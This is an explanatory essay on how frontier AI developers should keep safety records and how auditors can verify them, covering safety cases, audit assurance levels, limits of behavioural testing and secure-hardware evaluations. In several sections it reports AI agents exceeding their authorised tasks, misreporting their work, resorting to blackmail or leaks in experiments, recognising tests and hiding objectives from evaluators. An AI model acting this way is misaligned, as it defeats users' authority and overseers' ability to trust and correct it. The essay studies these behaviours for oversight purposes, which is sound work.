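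Finally, the record needs enough detail for someone else to repeat a test. That includes the exact version of the model, the instructions it was given, the tools it could use, the number of attempts, and the person or program that graded the answers. The developer must also keep that version of the model, because a test repeated on a later version is a test of a different model. Models' answers vary from run to run, so the auditor should expect a similar failure rate rather than identical answers.

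*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* proposes a similar checklist for developers' public safety claims, covering the threat, the threshold, the remaining risk, and what the developer will do as a result. It scores the quality of a document separately from confidence in the evidence. This is useful because a well-organised document may rely on tests that no outsider can see.

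### Five kinds of record

A developer's records fall into five kinds:

- *Plans* set out what the developer will test, which safeguards it will use, and what it will do if a test goes badly.
- *Decisions* identify who approved what, on which evidence, and over whose objections.
- *Test results* cover every run, including the failures.
- *Incidents* are particular events in which something went wrong or nearly did, including during the company's own use of a model.
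- *Outcomes after release* describe how the model behaves in ordinary use, with the total number of uses, so that an auditor can turn counts into rates.

A conformity audit mostly compares the developer's plans with its records of decisions and tests. An adequacy audit also needs records of incidents and outcomes, because these can show that a plan was bad even though the developer followed it perfectly. Records of decisions are probably the easiest to lose, since people often make them in meetings and chat messages.

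An incident record needs at least the date the developer discovered the event and the date it first told anyone else. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that OpenAI "seemingly" waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. With both dates, an auditor could check that claim and calculate the delay in days.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways while a small number of staff were using it. The existing pre-release tests had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. An auditor who had only the original test results would have had no reason to worry. An auditor who also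 had the incident records could check whether each failure led to a new test.

### An example entry

The entry below is invented. It records the release of an AI agent that writes and runs code for business customers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | The agent does nothing that its user has not authorised |
| Risk | The agent deletes data, or uses somebody's password, to finish a task |
| Threshold, set 11 January | An unauthorised action in at most 1 task per 1,000, with 95% confidence |
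| Test no. 118, 3–14 February | 6,000 simulated office tasks, each under an hour |
| Result | 1 task with an unauthorised action, so the rate is below 0.8 per 1,000 with 95% confidence |
| Dissent, 17 February | A test engineer objects that customers will set tasks lasting a whole day, and asks for 3,000 long tests |
| Decision, 20 February | Release to 200 customers without the long tests, which would take six weeks |
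| Safeguard | The agent must ask before it deletes files |
| Person responsible | The head of safety, by name |
| Date for review | 20 April, or two days after any serious incident |
| Later outcome, 20 April | Staff check a random 10,000 of 400,000 real tasks and find unauthorised actions in 31, of which 29 lasted over an hour. The developer limits tasks to an hour until the agent passes a longer test |

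The test was sound for short tasks, but it left out the longer tasks that caused the trouble. In real use the agent exceeded the threshold about threefold, and the engineer had predicted why. Without the line recording the engineer's dissent, an auditor reading the entry in May would see that the agent had passed its test and would attribute the later result to bad luck. The entry also gives the reason for refusing the engineer's request, so the authority can decide whether saving six weeks justified the risk.

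An entry this short works only if each line cites fuller documents, such as the test script and the engineer's own memo. The engineer should be able to add the memo without a manager's permission, because managers tend to soften objections when they summarize them.

Naming one responsible person is harder when several bodies share a decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. The record should contain both the recommendation and leadership's decision, because an auditor will be especially interested in cases where the two differ.

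### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model could complete difficult tasks with less human help than earlier models, but it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

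OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users about its work (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

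Companies rarely explain why they withheld a product, and OpenAI named specific faults. Even so, these statements contained almost nothing that an outsider could check:

| What OpenAI made public | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|
| The model did poorly on alignment tests, which measure how well it does what people want | Which tests, how many runs, and the predecessor's scores on the same tests |
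| It fell short of the company's bar | Where the bar was, who set it, and whether they set it before the tests |
| Researchers raised concerns | Their memos, and any arguments for releasing the model |
| OpenAI cancelled the release | Who decided, what other options they considered, and whether staff still use the model |
| OpenAI will work on making later models safer | What will change, and what result would permit a release |

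Without the scores, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the cancellation shows that its release process works. Cancelling a release because a model fell short of the required standard is much better evidence of a working process than a series of passes. But if earlier models had fallen equally short and OpenAI had released them anyway, the cancellation would look more like a response to a summer of bad publicity.

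An auditor could start with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor. It has sections on whether that model respected warnings, whether it deceived users about coding work or a broken search tool, and outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The auditor could ask for the same tests on GPT-6.1 Astra. The auditor would also need to check for the faults in later models, because OpenAI planned to build those on the same base model, as Jackson notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, includes a change log and a section on one form of deception. However, a report on a released model cannot replace a record of the decision to withhold an earlier one.

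The auditor would also need to know which policy applied. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties such as those in the EU's AI Act. It overlaps with the company's older framework, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. The decision record should therefore name the policy and its version.

Jackson thinks that OpenAI probably made the right decision but that no private company should make it. Better records would let outsiders check whether OpenAI fixed the faults, which they now have to take on trust, but would not settle who should decide.

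### How a safety case works

Even a complete record can leave the reader to work out whether the model is safe. In a safety case, the developer has to show that it is. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The *objectives* define what counts as safe enough, and the *scope* specifies the system and the conditions of use. The *arguments* give reasons why the system meets the objectives, and the *evidence* supports the arguments. The reader should assume that the system is unsafe until the arguments are convincing. It isn't enough for the developer to show that it followed a standard or used the latest tests.

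Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a chatbot that anyone with a free account can use. The top claim is that the chatbot does not pose an unacceptable risk, which they define as a chance of at least one in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tried. Put as a chain, it runs roughly as follows:

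1. The developer has identified every serious way in which the model could cause such a disaster.
2. For each one, experts have set a red line, a level of capability below which the disaster is not feasible.
3. Tests show that the model does not cross any red line.
4. The model will stay below the red lines after release, because the developer has left a margin for better prompting and some further training.

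Each step needs its own evidence, such as a report on how the experts chose the red lines, or the script and results of every test. The developer also states how confident it is in each step. In the sketch, the margin covers about a year of expected improvements, and the developer must write a new case once improvements to the model have used up that margin.

The arguments that connect evidence to claims are the easiest part to skip. Suppose a model gets most of 200 difficult chemistry questions wrong. That supports step 3 only if the questions resemble the hard parts of making a weapon, the testers got the model to do its best, and the model was not failing on purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises one published AI example for claiming that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks and giving evidence, but no argument connecting that evidence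 to the claim.

Doubt about any step lowers confidence in the top claim. If the developer is 95% confident in each of the four steps, and the doubts are independent, its confidence that all four hold is 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 81%. With 20 such steps it would be 36%. If confidence in step 1 alone drops to 50%, because nobody can be sure of having listed every danger, confidence in all four drops to 43%, and extra testing at step 3 could not raise it above 50%. If a step is false, the argument no longer gives a good reason to think the model is safe, though it may still be safe.

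A developer can strengthen the case for a claim by supporting it with separate arguments. If one argument is that a model won't attempt harm and another is that monitors would stop it, the top claim holds as long as either is right. If the two arguments are independent and each has a 90% chance of being right, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of safeguards that could support such arguments, including alignment training, isolated test environments and monitoring. But separate arguments often share an assumption. If both depend on the model behaving the same way in tests and in real use, and there is a 5% chance that it doesn't, the combined figure can't exceed 95%.

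These percentages are only judgements, but they show how demanding the limit of one in 10 million is. Suppose the argument has a one in 100 chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the chance of disaster that year is one in 1,000. That alone adds a risk of one in 100,000, which is 100 times the limit. For the gravest risks, most of the remaining danger may come from mistakes in the reasoning.

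### From nuclear licensing to Piper Alpha

Safety cases began in British nuclear regulation. A reactor fire at Windscale in 1957 led Parliament to introduce licences for nuclear sites, and Feakins and colleagues date the formal safety case to 1965. Operators had to persuade inspectors that their plants were safe, because no rulebook could cover several new reactor designs.

The offshore oil industry adopted the approach after a disaster in which records played a large part. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. They filled in a permit for this work, but the night crew knew only about a separate permit for pump maintenance that had not started. When the other pump failed that evening, the night crew switched on the one with the missing valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and the disaster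 killed 167 people.

Lord Cullen's public inquiry found in 1990 that workers had often ignored the permit procedure and that government inspections had been superficial. Cullen recommended that every operator submit to the regulator a safety case covering its major hazards, how it manages safety, and a refuge where the crew could survive a fire. Regulations in 1992 made this compulsory.

A safety case would have helped with the platform's layout and its lack of a safe refuge, but perhaps not with the permits. The operator would have described its permit procedure in the case, but the main problem was that the crew didn't follow it. To discover that, someone would have had to watch a few shift handovers or compare a week of permits with the work in progress. The two permits for one pump are also an example of a broken trace, because neither referred to the other.

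### The Nimrod Review

In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Decades-old design flaws had probably allowed fuel to reach a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. In the Nimrod Review of 2009, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

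Almost everyone involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as documentation of what they already believed. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear when it handed over the work. The Ministry of Defence's project team accepted the work, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed it without checking it properly. The dangerous pipe was among the hazards the safety case misjudged.

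An auditor who knew nothing about aircraft could have found that the case was unfinished by counting the unresolved hazards, which made up 70% of the total. Judging whether the engineers had rated the other 30% correctly would have taken a sceptical expert.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other safety cases. They were too long, consultants wrote them with little help from the people who flew or repaired the aircraft, and nobody updated them. He wanted them to be short, readable, proportionate to the risk, and written mainly by the people who had to use them. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" to stop authors from starting with the conclusion that the system was safe. He also recommended an independent military regulator, which the government created in 2010.

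The name "risk case" did not last. Feakins and colleagues say that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and they object to a recent suggestion that AI regulators should review a risk case alongside each safety case. They are right that Haddon-Cave meant the risk case to replace the safety case. But nobody had the job of doubting the Nimrod safety case, so paying someone to argue that an AI model is dangerous still seems sensible.

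### Safety cases for AI

Buhl and colleagues combined many of these ideas for frontier AI in 2024. A safety framework applies to the whole company, while a safety case applies to one model in one setting. A developer could use the case to show that it had followed its framework, but the case must also justify the framework by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough. A conformity audit can use the evidence that the developer followed its framework, and an adequacy audit can examine the justification, which developers' frameworks often leave out.

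Developers have started to accept the idea in principle. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the GPT-6.1 Astra news, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

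Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not much of the method. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished and are based on whether tests have found anything bad. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of choices engineers made throughout its design, and that tests are only one part of the argument that it is safe. An AI developer would likewise have to record whether it removed dangerous material from the training data, and whether it considered that a new design might make the model's reasoning harder to read. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case only rubber-stamps a decision.

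This criticism is persuasive because some risks arise before release, as the failures that OpenAI found during internal use show. OpenAI's proposal to require documents during training would address part of the criticism. But Feakins and colleagues rely on the success of safety cases elsewhere, and Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence of that success. Practitioners mostly think that safety cases work, but they presumably also thought well of the Nimrod's flawed safety case.

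Engineers also understand how the parts of an engine produce its behaviour, while an AI developer often can't predict what a change in training will do. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), by a doctoral student in the same University of York research community, argues that safety engineers' methods lead to unsolved scientific questions when applied to advanced AI. The first step is to draw a boundary around the system. Too small a boundary leaves out risks that the developer should address, and too large a one includes risks that the developer can't control. It isn't obvious where the boundary should go for an agent that can install software and open accounts on other websites.

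Some critics would drop safety cases altogether. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases encourage bad reasoning, and would have developers concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Someone who has to defend a conclusion will look harder for support than for problems. But every release implies a judgement that the model is safe enough, and an auditor can challenge that judgement more easily if the argument for it is written down.

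### Costs and trade secrets

Good records take time and money. The researchers who run the tests are also the people best able to write the records, and a developer must store old versions of its models. The authority could limit the burden by requiring more detail when the stakes are higher. A minor update might need a one-page entry, while the release of a much more capable model would need a full safety case.

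Because a candid memo can hurt a company in court, its lawyers may tell staff to raise concerns only by telephone, or to send them through a lawyer so that they become legally privileged and the company can withhold them. The law should therefore require developers to keep dissent and test results in ordinary records, and should protect the employees who write them.

Records also contain secrets. A detailed test report may reveal how the developer trained the model, and a list of prompts that defeat its safeguards would be a gift to an attacker. Publishing everything would be reckless, but if developers publish only what they like, outsiders learn little. Access in layers is a reasonable compromise:

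- The public gets a summary, with a note of what the developer withheld and why.
- The auditor gets the full record under a duty of confidentiality.
- The most sensitive items, such as working attacks, stay on the developer's premises, where the auditor can read them but not copy them.

Laws already divide access in similar ways. In the EU, technical files go to the authorities, and California requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Secure hardware may eventually let an auditor confirm a test result without seeing the model. For now, a developer can publish the hash of a secret document, which doesn't reveal the contents but lets an auditor confirm later that the document hasn't changed.

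### Records that software writes

Software will have to write many of these records, because a fleet of AI agents can take millions of actions a day, too many for employees to record. Automatic logs are also cheap to produce, have accurate timestamps, and don't depend on anyone's memory.

The model should not keep its own log, however. One of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults was that it gave inaccurate accounts of its work, and an auditor who relied on those accounts would repeat the errors. A separate program, which the agent can't alter, should record each command, each file the agent opens and each approval it receives. Even then, the log won't show why the company allowed what happened. If a manager approves a release in a minute and an AI system writes three pages of reasons afterwards, the auditor will learn nothing about the decision from those pages, even though they will read well.

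In two papers from January 2026, researchers are more hopeful about automation. The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier argue that AI systems will soon do many compliance tasks cheaply, which weakens the usual objection that early regulation burdens innovation and favours large firms. A legislature could pass a law that takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. The computer scientists Bill Marino and Nicholas Lane think companies can keep up with AI regulation only by using algorithms that run throughout a system's life and steer it towards compliance as conditions change. They present design goals for such algorithms and a dataset for testing them.

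Automation would help most with duties that are already precise. Software can calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio every night and alert the employer when it falls below 0.8. It can also check that every test has a result and that no review date has passed. This would greatly help small deployers, who can't afford a compliance department. But for a frontier developer, the hard part is finding out whether the model is dangerous, and cheaper paperwork does little to help with that. O'Keefe and Frazier's delayed law would also need someone to decide when AI had become good enough, and developers would have a reason to say it hadn't.

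AI-written documents could also make the Nimrod problem worse. A 500-page safety case used to be evidence that somebody had at least spent months on it, but an AI system can now write one in an afternoon. Auditors can use AI to read it, but if both sides use similar models, the auditor's model may miss the same problems the developer's model missed. An authority could respond by capping the main argument at, say, 30 pages and requiring the person who signed it to defend it in an interview without notes.

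## What an audit can establish

An outsider can audit a developer's records for conformity or adequacy. A conformity auditor checks whether the developer did what its own plan or the law required, and an adequacy auditor checks whether the plan was good enough to reach the goal. Both can use a model evaluation as evidence, but the evaluation alone isn't enough to answer either question.

Suppose a developer promises that its models won't help amateurs break into company networks. It plans to give each new model 50 hacking challenges and add safeguards if the model solves 40 or more. A new model solves 31, so the developer releases it without the safeguards.

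The model solves 31 of the 50 challenges. A conformity auditor confirms that staff ran every challenge before the release, that the score is correct, and that the right manager approved the decision, so the developer passes. An adequacy auditor asks where the threshold of 40 came from, and discovers that the 31 solved challenges include every step needed to break into a typical small firm. The developer followed the plan faithfully, but the plan fails this second audit because its threshold was too lax.

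A developer with an adequate plan and a sound threshold can still fail a conformity audit, for example by releasing a harmless model two days before finishing the tests. The authority should penalise that developer for breaking its own rule, but it should make a developer with a lax threshold change the threshold.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) also distinguishes "compliance" reviews from "adequacy" reviews. It notes that two AI companies, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. This commitment is useful, but the lax developer described above could make it too.

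### The missing standards

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a review by independent experts who have deep and secure access to non-public information. The experts verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and they evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The evaluation is necessary because an auditor could confirm that a company "thought about safety before deploying this system" without learning anything about the risk.

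However, Brundage and colleagues point out that existing regulations contain few substantive standards to audit against. They generally require a company to have some kind of safety and security policy, and in some jurisdictions the policy need not be detailed or meet particular criteria. If a legislature added compulsory audits to such a law, auditors would only check whether developers had followed plans they wrote for themselves, and the developer with the threshold of 40 would pass every year.

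An adequacy auditor can use industry practice, international standards or expert opinion instead, but two competent auditors may then disagree, and the developer can dispute whichever conclusion it dislikes. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular solution, but they mention proposals for governments to set a level of risk that developers must stay below, while private bodies work out efficient ways to stay below it. This would be a form of goal-based regulation, and it would give an adequacy auditor a definite standard to compare a plan with.

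The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, is trying to develop good practice with the industry. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says this work could later inform formal technical standards, but that AISI isn't seeking to mandate requirements. Auditors may therefore have to wait some time for binding standards.

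### Four levels of assurance

Even with a clear standard, an auditor can assess each examined part correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor might examine the public chatbot and miss a riskier model that staff use internally, or might approve a chatbot whose filters the company loosens a week later. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A company may also secure its public service well but leave the servers that hold its model weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to regulate the whole company.

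They propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how far they can trust an audit's conclusion. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
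| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, full safety cases, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rule for this model | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their weights, training data, any process or decision, internal messages about safety | The company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
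| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company's computers, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company is complying, even if it has tried hard to cheat | Wholly new ways of cheating |

In the hacking example, a limited audit could include the auditor's own challenges, which might reveal that the score understates the model's ability. But the auditor would largely rely on the company's account of how it made the release decision. The moderate level is the first at which auditors repeat the company's own tests and compare its policies with what staff do, so a law that relies on compliance records should probably require at least a moderate audit.

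Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as the minimum for frontier AI, and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first limited audits, but acknowledge that some other industries wouldn't call such a review an audit. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, which stand to gain if audits become common, but they say openly what each level of assurance would miss.

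One estimate from January 2026 was that high assurance might be feasible by early 2027 and very high assurance by late 2027, if large investments began soon. At these levels the auditor has to establish that the records are true and that nothing important is missing from them. The second task is the main obstacle, because an employee could, for example, carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick and leave no record.

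### What behavioural tests can't verify

Some questions may be beyond any test of behaviour, however good the auditor's access to the results. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will stay under human control, and has only limited ability to cause a catastrophe.
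2. The evidence comes mainly from behavioural tests, in which testers watch what the model does.
3. A model that hides an objective during the tests produces the same results as a model that never had one.
4. Behavioural tests therefore can't verify that a hidden objective is absent.

Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as evidence for many narrower claims, such as that a model's bias is within a limit or that it has a certain ability. The model solved 31 challenges, which proves that it can solve them. Its failure on the other 19 is much weaker evidence that it can't solve those, because it may have performed below its ability.

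To support the first two premises, they compared 21 laws, guidelines and other documents with the access that outside testers normally get. In the seven cases they discuss most closely, testers could never verify every kind of claim. The comparison rests partly on judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text. For the third premise, they cite experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with the company's. The models also distinguished tests from real use. In another experiment, researchers examined a model's internal activity and found a change that nobody could have seen in its answer. The model's intention to refuse a request dropped sharply partway through its reasoning, before it began to answer.

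The first premise is the weakest. If Brundage and colleagues are right that most laws only require developers to have a policy, then few require proof that hidden objectives are absent. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer may satisfy a law with its own statements and documents even when outsiders cannot check the underlying claim. Their argument therefore works better as a warning against treating those documents as proof than as evidence that developers are failing to comply.

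The third premise matters most when a model can recognise a test, an ability that Seth and Sankarapu list among the features of AI agents that make behavioural tests insufficient. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and has a test that would expose 95% of models with that tendency. A clean result would lower the chance to about 0.6%. But if nine out of ten models with the tendency would recognise the test and behave well during it, a clean result would lower the chance only to about 9%. Repeating the test thousands of times wouldn't help much, since a model that recognised it once would probably do so again.

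A failed test is still a good reason to withhold a model, but an authority should not accept a passed test alone as proof of compliance. The developer should also record how often the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, describes audits before release as one part of oversight, alongside monitoring models in use and investigating incidents. An authority could rely more on monitoring and investigation, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

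The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that an authority needs to know that serious harm is unlikely, and seldom needs to know whether a model has a hidden objective. A developer can surround an AI agent with controls designed to work even if the agent is trying to cause harm, such as a separate monitor, narrow permissions, and human approval for anything irreversible. Testers can then attack the controls directly. Seth and Sankarapu answer that controls limit risk only while they work, and that laws often concern the model itself.

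This answer is weaker against a goal-based law, because the legislature can define the goal as a result, for example that an agent does nothing its user has not authorised, and accept controls as one way to achieve it. But controls don't protect anyone from a thief who copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Tests of the controls also depend on the skill of the testers, who may be less inventive than the model.

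Seth and Sankarapu want to add evidence from inside the model. A probe is a simple statistical tool that looks for signs of a property in a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They would combine probes with tests that disable parts of a model to see whether its refusals depend on them, and with comparisons of the model before and after its safety training.

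They concede that these methods might also create false confidence. A probe may respond to something that has little to do with the behaviour, and a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. The full set of checks is also not yet practical for the largest models under secure conditions. They propose a voluntary trial first, and if it fails, they want governments to narrow the claims that developers must support. That would be better than keeping a goal that nobody can check, because under such a goal developers would offer whatever evidence they had and auditors would have no basis for refusing it.

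### Checking claims without exposing secrets

Auditors can read secret material on the developer's premises without removing or copying it. Companies planning a merger use similar "clean rooms" to examine each other's confidential data. The developer can divide the most sensitive material among several auditors so that no one person sees it all. Auditors can read candid memos and follow a decision from one document to the next, but the developer still controls the building and may hide an embarrassing project from them.

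The developer should not be able to see the auditors' tests, because it could train its next model to pass them. Auditors can plant unusual strings of text among their questions. If a later model reproduces those strings, the developer probably trained it on the test.

Auditors can check a random sample of decisions instead of reading every record. Suppose a developer made 400 decisions about safety in a year and an auditor examines 60 of them at random. If managers skipped a required check in 20 of the 400, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one of those cases. If they skipped it only once, for the most dangerous model, the chance is 15%. Random sampling can therefore reveal a repeated failure but will probably miss an isolated one, so the auditor should always examine the riskiest decisions as well.

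The auditor also has to draw the sample from a complete list of decisions, because a sample can't include a decision that nobody wrote down. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that AI developers often treat documentation as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry.

Interviews can reveal some of what the documents leave out. The workers on Piper Alpha could have told an auditor that colleagues often ignored the permit procedure. An auditor might ask five engineers separately what happens when a test result arrives late, and compare their answers with the written policy. But employees forget, fear for their jobs or want to protect their company, so interviews are often more useful for finding the right documents than for proving what happened.

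Repeating a test can expose a false or lucky score. If the auditor repeats the 50 hacking challenges and the model solves 30, the reported score of 31 is credible. If the model solves 45, the developer tested badly, tested a different model or reported the wrong number. But repeating a weak test shows only that the developer reported the result accurately. The auditor must also confirm that the tested model is the one customers use.

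### Tests in secure hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a way to run a test when the developer won't reveal its model and the auditor won't reveal the questions. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area inside a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The method has five steps:

1. The hardware starts the sealed area and signs a statement of exactly which software is running there. Both sides check the statement.
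2. The developer sends in its model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted so that only the sealed area can read them.
3. The test runs and produces a single score.
4. The hardware signs a record that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and anyone can look up this record in a public log.
5. When a customer later uses the model in the same kind of hardware, the customer receives signed proof that the answer came from the model that earned that score.

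The signature rules out several simple deceptions, such as testing one model and selling another, or changing a score afterwards. It also catches honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version. It can't show that the test questions were good, that the model didn't recognise the test, or that the developer has no more dangerous model.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the method on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The sealed area had too little memory for the full model, so they compressed it. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. Processing 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, cost $5.80 in the sealed area and $0.12 on the graphics processor, which was also about 100 times as fast. The researchers expect that secure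 graphics processors could reduce the extra cost to about five times the ordinary cost.

Frontier models are much larger, and in 2025 the secure hardware could not spread one model across several graphics processors. An auditor could test a compressed copy, but a copy that loses 7.5 percentage points on general knowledge may also lose some dangerous abilities, so a reassuring result might not apply to the original. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and AISI have tried a similar system on secure graphics processors, though only with small models that customers don't use.

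Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. The two sides could run the same test on hardware from several makers, so that a sceptic could choose which maker's signature to trust. But each extra machine would hold another copy of the model and the questions, and a flaw in any one machine could leak both.

### How quickly an audit goes stale

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Suppose the developer in the hacking example connects its model to a web browser a month after the audit, and the model can then solve 43 of the 50 challenges, which crosses even the developer's lax threshold. The weights haven't changed, so their hash still matches the signed record, and the old score is still genuine.

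The timing of each check would depend on how fast its subject changes. An auditor would review matters that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a release, once or twice a year. A major training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor changes in filters, tools and the model's behaviour. Reviewing only releases would catch some dangers too late, since AISI finds that risks now emerge while developers are still building a model.

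Every audit conclusion would specify the version of the model, its safety settings and how customers access it. If any of these changed materially, the conclusion would lapse or go back to the auditor for review. There is no consensus on which changes are material. If developers decide, they can call every change minor, just as employers in New York could decide that the hiring law didn't cover them. A law could instead list changes that always suspend a conclusion, such as a new tool, a weaker filter or further training, and leave it to the developer to persuade the auditor that a particular change is harmless.

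## Who hires, pays and supervises the auditors

A developer that has to persuade an auditor can choose one who is easy to persuade. In most industries, the company that needs an audit picks the auditor, pays the bill and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Suppose a developer adds safeguards only when a model solves 40 of 50 hacking challenges. One audit firm would ask where that threshold came from, while another would only confirm the score. The developer can hire the second firm without bribing anyone, and the first will notice why it lost the work. Audit firms can also win clients by doing less for a lower price, since a company that only wants a certificate gains nothing from extra testing.

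### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Each plant hired a private firm to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its air and wastewater, and report to the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, the board could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were presumably making up some of the numbers.

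Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. Their experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions during 2009 and 2010. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- *Assignment:* the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
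- *Payment:* a central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for the measurements and a modest profit.
- *Re-checks:* engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- *Bonuses:* in the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

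The engineers also re-checked some of the plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings, compared with 19% of the engineers', fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

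Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly on the plants assigned to them under the new one. The way plants hired and paid their auditors therefore explains much of the dishonesty.

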